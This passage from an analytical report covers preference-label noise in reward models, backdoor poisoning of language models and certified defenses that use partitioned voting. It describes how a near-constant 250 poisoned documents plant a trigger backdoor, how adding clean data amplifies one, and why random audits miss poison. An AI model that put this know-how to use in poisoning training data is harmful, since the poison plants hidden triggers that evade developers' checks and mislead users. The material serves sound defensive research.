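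Random swaps are uniform flips, so the theory of label noise predicts this pattern. In the usual reward model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. If 90% prefer it, the difference is 2.2. Swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers the observed share to 77% and the difference to 1.2, but the first answer still scores higher. A smaller difference is not an error in itself, since halving every score would leave all the rankings unchanged.

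It can still be a sign of damage. Wu had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the uncorrupted model to judge the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose, and vanished when half the labels were wrong. This was inevitable, because random labels contain no information at that rate. But the corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of answers it could choose from, so a company that watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

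The average error rate also predicts the damage poorly. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Mistakes are also most likely on pairs with small margins. For example, language models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their preference had been weak.

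### Modelling the errors or buying clean labels

If errors depend on the pair, a correction with a single rate is not enough. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability f for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. Let p be the probability, according to the language model, that the recorded preference is the true one. Training then minimises

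−log((1 − f)p + f(1 − p)).

At f = 0 this is the ordinary loss. At f = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 it trains the model toward the opposite of its label.

With 40% of labels flipped in the UltraFeedback preference data, a billion-parameter model trained with the method ranked 70.8% of clean pairs correctly, against 54.1% for the best competing method. But the researchers chose which pairs to flip using a formula based on the same kinds of features the method uses, so the errors followed a pattern it could learn, even though it was given only some of those features. Without added flips, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for standard training. The method may have shown no advantage there because the data set had few real errors, or because those errors didn't follow the assumed pattern.

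We generally cannot tell a weak preference from a high error rate using noisy labels alone, as the anchor-point examples showed for emails. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses clean labels for 5% of the training data. One network estimates two error rates for every example, one for each possible true label. The method uses these rates to recover the likely true labels, and adjusts the rates until the recovered labels match the clean ones on similar examples. It then applies loss correction with each example's own rates.

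The table shows how well reward models predicted clean labels on three data sets. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Clean labels used | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ignored | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching, which keeps low-loss examples | No | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM, the best without clean labels | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
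| TrainRef, the best competitor with clean labels | Yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all examples | Yes | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Selecting examples by their loss helped only a little. Clean labels did not guarantee a better result, since TrainRef barely beat SelectiveRM. Most of CleanRM's advantage came from estimating a rate for each example. These errors were artificial too, and each label rated a single answer instead of comparing two, so the ranking may not hold for human comparisons. Clean labels can also be used to measure whether a correction has helped, regardless of the method.

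### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Wrong preference labels do harm in proportion to how common they are, but backdoors do not. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

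At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. When the researchers planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same for another kind of backdoor, but with a higher threshold, so 250 documents are not always enough.

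Souly and colleagues found that a larger clean data set did not dilute the poison in their experiments, contrary to the usual intuition. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken one of the backdoors they studied.

A smaller corrupted fraction can even have a larger effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. The researchers then added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, which reduced the corrupted fraction from 100% to 4.8%. The resulting model answered in German for 72% of prompts with the trigger and none without it.

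Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for equally long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

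1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and the share stays at 3%.

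The effect also appeared in a small image classifier and, more weakly, in a test with harmful behaviour, where the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The language models were small, and Clarke and colleagues did not test training from scratch. The regression model also does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data. But the experiments show that a batch of data can pass a test on its own and still do harm as part of a larger set.

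### Why the theorems still hold

The classification theorems bound the average error on clean inputs. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one of every billion genuine documents. A model that fails every time it sees the phrase adds one billionth to its average error, which is within any bound in this report. More generally, if the average error is at most e, the error on a group of inputs with share s is at most e/s. When s is smaller than e, this bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out failure on every input in the group.

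Under Huber's model, each kind of input is protected because its good examples stay in the data, but a trigger phrase that almost never occurs has virtually no good examples. In a training set of 100 million documents, we would expect 0.1 genuine documents with the phrase, against 250 poisoned ones. Poisoned documents make up 0.00025% of the whole set but more than 99.9% of the documents with the phrase. Making the clean data 20 times larger adds about two genuine documents with the phrase, so 99% of the documents with it are still poisoned. This probably helps explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but it does not explain why an attack needs 250 of them instead of 100.

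Clarke and colleagues' result is also compatible with the theorems because a guarantee that improves as ε falls describes the worst contamination at each ε. The harm from one particular contamination need not fall with ε.

A low ε is therefore evidence about average performance on inputs like the clean ones, but not evidence of safety when someone can choose the inputs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists performance on clean data and the success rate of the attack as separate measures. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the first. A random audit is also unlikely to find the attack. Checking 370 documents is enough to put a ceiling of 1% on ε, but it would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents among 100 million.

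### Guarantees that count corrupted examples

A different kind of guarantee gives the number of corrupted examples it would take to change the prediction for one particular input. A known way to get one is to split the training data into parts, train a classifier on each, and combine their predictions by voting. A fixed rule must assign each example to a part based on its own content, and the training must be repeatable.

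Suppose the firm splits its 10,000 emails into 101 parts, and 81 classifiers call a new email a complaint while 20 disagree. One planted email can enter only one part and change one vote. If 30 of the emails were planted, the vote without them would still have been at least 51 to 50 for a complaint. If the attacker edits existing emails instead, each edit can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers 15 edits.

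This guarantee holds for any input, including one with a trigger, and requires no assumption about the clean distribution or the amount of clean data. However, it ensures only that the planted emails did not determine the answer, which may still be wrong for other reasons. The method also leaves each classifier with about 100 emails to learn from instead of 10,000.

The drawbacks are much greater for language models. Protecting against 250 added documents requires splitting the data into at least 501 parts, even if the vote is unanimous. Each model would then train on about 500 million tokens instead of 260 billion. Voting is also simple only for short answers such as labels. Splitting the data by source can be more practical. If all the documents from one website go into the same part, an attacker who controls that website can change only one vote, however many documents the site contributes.
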